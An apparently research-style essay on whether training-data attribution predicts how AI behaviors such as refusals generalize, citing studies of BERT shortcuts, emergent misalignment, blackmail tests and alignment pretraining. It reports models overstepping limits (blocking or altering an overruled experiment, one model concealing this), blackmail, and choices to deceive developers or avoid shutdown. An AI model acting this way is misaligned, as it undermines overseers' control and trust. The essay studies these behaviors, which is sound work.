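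In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They used the same sentence pairs each time and changed only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs from the same dataset.

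The researchers then used HANS, a test set designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second, which is wrong for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like these, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Since all 100 models learned from the same examples, no description of the examples could explain the difference.

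Attribution partly answers this objection because it uses the gradients of one trained model, so its scores depend on what that model learned as well as on the data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence that BERT models that use syntax and those that rely on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss. Influence functions describe the basin where a model ended up, so they could give different lists of influential training examples for the two kinds of model, though they cannot show why training led to one basin or the other.

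There is also evidence that influential examples can share a meaningful structure. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on Wikipedia text and studied 15 points of grammar, such as the agreement of "themselves" with its subject. For each one, they filtered out sentences that showed the pattern directly, then selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger for every point of grammar in every model.

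The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did. But where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For a test of "themselves" after a long subject with a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has the reflexive pronoun and a subject but no relative clause.

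Removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar also lowered performance on related points by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for unrelated points. The features those sentences shared therefore helped predict which other abilities depended on them. The developer wants to make the same kind of inference about refusals.

Dai and colleagues studied grammar, where linguists have long worked out which sentences belong together. There is no comparable theory of refusals, so it is easy to pick the wrong shared feature. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The quick recovery came largely from a difference in response length, although it looked as if the examples had taught good behavior. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning,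 the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Word overlap in language-inference models

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used attribution to look for the word-overlap shortcut. They fine-tuned part of a BERT model on 10,000 sentence pairs, and it reached 84.6% accuracy on ordinary pairs. To check the attribution scores, they removed the 10% of training pairs that most supported a given answer and retrained the model. Its confidence in its answers fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% had almost no effect.

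In one test, the model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager." The most influential training pairs included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price." If the model had used a rule about the passive voice, we might expect these pairs to contain passives. What they have in common is that each pair shares words, so the model may have reached the right answer by matching words.

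To measure this across many tests, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training pair's influence score, *s*(*z*), to the overlap in words between its two sentences:

$$\text{overlap}(z) \approx a\,s(z)^2 + b\,s(z) + c$$

A large positive *a* means that the most influential pairs, whether for or against the answer, share more words than other pairs do.

| Test pairs | Average value of *a* (thousandths) |
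|---|---|
| HANS, model answered "implied" | 3.28 |
| HANS, model answered "not implied" | 3.30 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.65 |

Attribution exposed a weakness here, but word overlap was just as common among the influential pairs when the model answered "not implied", even though the shortcut would lead to "implied". The list showed that the model was sensitive to overlap, but not which answer it would give.

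Han and colleagues say that the influential examples must share a feature before one can conclude that the model used it, but that this is not sufficient. Even the first condition may be too strong for large language models, because well-learned phrases can be missing from the influential examples. Han and colleagues also knew to look for the overlap shortcut because earlier work had proposed it, whereas someone reading a list of influential refusals may have no such hypothesis.

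### Influence away from the query

An influence score measures a training example's effect on one query or set of queries, and the model may depend on different examples for other queries. In the same BERT model, the link between influence and word overlap was a fifth as strong on ordinary sentence pairs as on HANS. Generalizing from HANS would have exaggerated how much the model relied on overlap in ordinary use.

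Small changes to a query can also change which training examples rank as most influential. When Han and colleagues deleted the word that counted most against the model's answer, only 33% of the ten most influential training pairs stayed in the top ten. When they deleted a word of middling importance, 79% stayed. A changed ranking does not always mean that the model used a different rule, because examples that teach the same thing can swap places.

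A new cue can also compete with an old one. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of some HANS pairs, the value of *a* for word overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and negation went from uncommon to more common than average among the most influential pairs. Refusals may be vulnerable in a similar way. Olmo 2 refused a plain request to write false information about a competitor but complied when the request also set a word limit.

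A developer can calculate influence for many harmful requests that vary in subject, language and format, then check whether the same examples rank highly each time. It is quicker to compare the query vectors (the curvature-adjusted gradients used to compute the scores), since requests whose vectors point in similar directions depend on similar examples.

This check is useful, but someone has to write a request before calculating the influence on it, and they could then give that request to the model and see what happens. Attribution adds something only if agreement among the requests people have written indicates what will happen on requests they have not thought of.

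The training examples alone also don't determine how far a behavior spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning produced uneven misalignment across test questions. The model's activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The spread therefore depends partly on how the model already represented each new question, which a list of fine-tuning examples cannot show. Tracing influence back into pretraining might supply that information, but it would take much more computation.

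### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit to its source. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4, and the company noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

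The investigators then compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some of which contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and some of which did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favored the answers with these words. Because the origin was a reward, searching a fixed dataset for influential examples would not have been enough to find it.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A developer who knew only when the reward was applied might reasonably have predicted that the metaphors would increase only under the Nerdy instructions.

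OpenAI suggests that the model carried the habit over to other settings and later training reinforced it. Developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Because of both processes, knowing where a behavior began doesn't reliably show where it will appear.

The evidence for the reward's role is strong but incomplete. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but it does not describe a comparison between two models that differed only in that reward. The habit can also increase by the same proportion in two settings and remain much more common in the original one. For example, if it doubles from 1 response in 100 to 2 in 100 with the instructions, and from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 without them, it is still 100 times as common with them.

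### Blackmail and training on reasons

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a harder case, because the behavior matters for safety and the suspected origin is a whole stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues attributed the blackmail mainly to pretraining, partly because training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. They also ran a smaller version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on alignment data. Misaligned behavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off, which suggests the safety training failed to remove a tendency that was already there.

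The evidence is weaker against another explanation the researchers considered, that training for other skills had encouraged the blackmail. The smaller version concentrated on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning in a related experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so neither experiment tested whether training on coding or other work could have contributed.

The team's attempts to fix the problem provide better evidence about generalization. The table compares training on dilemmas like those in the tests with training on chats in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. It shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved in a misaligned way after each, compared with 22% before either kind of training.

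| Training data | Before improving the answers | After improving the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI faces a dilemma, as in the tests | 15% | About 3% with 30 million tokens, 1% with 85 million |
| A user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 19% | About 1% with 3 million tokens |

The researchers improved the two sets of training answers differently. For the dilemmas like those in the tests, they added instructions that led the model to reason more about its values as it wrote the answers. For the advice chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to think and behave. In both cases, the improved answers accounted for most of the effect. Training on advice chats without the rewriting worked no better than training on scenarios close to the test, so being unlike the test was not enough to make the data effective.

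Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misbehavior, while the model trained on advice chats, which were unlike the test, did best. A similar difference appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

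According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models trained on scenarios like those in the test, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere for those two than for later models. This is the best support for the argument so far, because knowing the origin changes how much the same test result should count. However, Anthropic knew which models had been trained on such scenarios from its own training records and did not need influence scores.

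Attribution might also have been little help in finding the remedy. In their paper on steering pretraining, Matlin and colleagues point out that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Even a perfect search for the source of the blackmail might have returned science fiction, without any sign that training on advice about a user's dilemma would fix the behavior.

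It is still uncertain how far the new training generalizes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by placing recent models in simulated jobs. In one simulation, the model plays an AI research assistant whose managers have overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

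Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by adjusting this scenario against Opus 4.5, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The rates still limit what anyone can infer from the blackmail test. If the Claude models had learned never to override the people in charge, they should have left the experiment alone. A rule against deceiving or threatening people would fit both results, as would many other rules.

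### Pretraining on text about AI

Anthropic's experiments did not show what a model would have been like without the suspected pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the text about AI and keeping the rest of the training largely the same. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

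The researchers then described situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one. One set of questions was based on articles, and the researchers had written nearly 3,000 synthetic documents of each kind around each question. A second set, based on textbook chapters, had no matching documents. The table shows the share of bad choices before any post-training.

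| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop after filtering is direct evidence that existing text about AI contributes to these choices, which fits Anthropic's explanation. The filter removed about 9% of the documents and covered AI in general, so the drop can't be attributed to science fiction specifically. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, because a run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so they could not measure the variation between runs.

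After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This improvement carried over to the textbook questions, whereas the documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference there. The two sets of documents had the same format and subjects, but their effects generalized differently, and nobody could have predicted this from the documents' origin alone.

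The textbook questions closely resemble the training data. They cover similar subjects, use the same two-choice format and come from the same question-writing model. In March 2026, OpenAI's follow-up study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used tests much less like the training data. The team trained one copy of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, and a second copy on the same amount about badly behaved AIs. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then received further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety material.

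On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than before, and they were smaller still on the textbook questions. On most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and on one test the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

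Success on held-out questions was therefore a poor guide to success in realistic work, at least for this model. There may have been too little text, but Tice and colleagues saw large effects from only about 500 million tokens late in training. The later reinforcement learning may matter more, since Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI trained its models only on reasoning tasks.

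### Two profiles behind the same refusal

Suppose two models both refuse to explain how to blow up a house and score the same on a standard safety test. For one model, the most influential training examples are near-copies of the question, each followed by a stock refusal. For the other, they are refusals of many kinds of request that give varied reasons why helping would hurt someone. If the argument works, these attribution profiles should predict different behavior on new inputs.

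| New input | If near-copies matter most | If varied reasons matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in new words | Refusals become less common as the wording changes | Refusals stay about as common |
| "How do I blow up a balloon?" | The model often refuses | The model answers |
| The house request in Korean or Turkish | Refusals are much less common than in English | Refusals are nearly as common, at least in a large model |
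| An agent with a shopping tool, asked to buy materials to blow up a house | The agent usually goes ahead | The agent refuses more often, but less reliably than in chat |

Researchers can test rewordings by writing versions that differ increasingly from the original and plotting the refusal rate against the size of the difference. They should include harmless requests with similar words, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones.

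For other languages, researchers can calculate how much the top English examples influence the model's response to the translated request, as Grosse and colleagues did for the shutdown query, and then count refusals. If the examples still have influence but the model no longer refuses, they matter in both languages but are not enough to produce the behavior in the other language.

Agent tasks are the hardest test because both profiles consist of chats. Anthropic's older safety training was adequate for chat but not for agents. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-style training tasks sped up improvement on the agent tests, even though the tasks never required the tools. A profile that includes refusals with tools present would therefore give better reason to expect an agent to behave safely than one without them.

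To compare profiles fairly, researchers need a measure of breadth. They could sort the influential refusals by type of harm and let $p_g$ be the share of positive influence that comes from type *g*. The effective number of types is then

$$B = \frac{1}{\sum_g p_g^2}$$

If 90% of the influence comes from refusals about explosives and the rest is spread evenly over ten other types of request, *B* is about 1.2. If the influence is spread evenly over 20 types, *B* is 20. However, 20 types that all receive the same stock apology would also score 20. To separate the effect of the reasons given in refusals from the effect of the apologies, researchers could keep the influential requests, replace the reasons with a stock refusal, and retrain the model.

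A controlled experiment could train four versions of the same base model on data with either a few types of harmful request or many, and either stock refusals or reasons. Variety and reasons need to be tested separately because training on reasons does not always make a model safer. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the model trained on reasons alone was less safe on one of the two tests. The researchers would train each version several times, record predictions from the attribution profiles without knowing which data each model was trained on, and only then run the new tests.

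The profiles also have to predict something that an ordinary test score does not. Across many models, researchers could fit

$$R_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta R_{\text{test}} + \gamma B$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the refusal rate on the standard test and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the rate on new kinds of harmful input. The argument predicts that γ is positive. If it is close to zero, knowing the origin has added nothing to the test score.

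A version of this experiment needs no new training. McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 BERT models, which score nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on HANS. Researchers could check whether the models whose influential examples show less word overlap are the ones that handle swapped subjects and objects correctly. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to score 10,000 training pairs for one test pair. At that speed, running 30 test pairs on each of the 100 models would take about 500 GPU-hours.

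### Is evidence of narrowness stronger?

Showing that a behavior is narrow is usually easier than showing that it is broad. If near-copies dominate the attribution profile, a developer can reword the request, and a few failures are enough to show that the refusal is narrow. If the profile is broad, the claim it supports covers more inputs than anyone can list, and each successful test covers only a few of them. The documents about well-behaved AIs looked broadly effective on the textbook questions, and the effect disappeared only when OpenAI tested agents.

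Attribution can also reveal weakness behind a good score. On sentences that tested grammar involving the word "only", the models trained by Dai and colleagues were right 82% of the time. Retraining without the most influential 2.5% of the corpus lowered their accuracy by 42 percentage points more than removing random sentences did. The researchers suggest that such an ability may be fragile. But a model could learn a general rule from a few very clear examples, so depending on few examples doesn't necessarily mean failing on new inputs.

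The strength of a profile as evidence depends on how often the method makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a model is equally likely to have learned a broad rule or a narrow one. Suppose also that a broad rule produces a varied profile 80% of the time, while a narrow rule produces a near-copy profile only 60% of the time because well-learned stock phrases leave weak gradients. A near-copy profile then raises the probability of a narrow rule from 50% to 75%, and a varied profile raises the probability of a broad rule from 50% to 67%.

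A varied profile can be stronger evidence than a near-copy profile when a keyword filter selects the examples, because the filter fills the list with near-copies whatever the model has learned. Suppose it produces a near-copy profile for 90% of models with narrow rules and 50% of those with broad rules, and that both kinds of rule are equally likely at the start. Finding near-copies then raises the probability of a narrow rule from 50% to only 64%, while a varied profile raises the probability of a broad rule to 83%. No study has measured these error rates for refusals.

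Narrow training can also have broad effects, as the goblin habit and emergent misalignment both show. So if a refusal traces back to near-copies in the training data, that is a reason not to rely on it in other situations, but it doesn't prove that it will fail there. Known cases probably make narrow training seem to spread more often than it does, because people tend to investigate a strange habit when it appears outside the context it was trained in. For example, people probably wouldn't have investigated the goblin habit if it had appeared only for users who chose the Nerdy personality.
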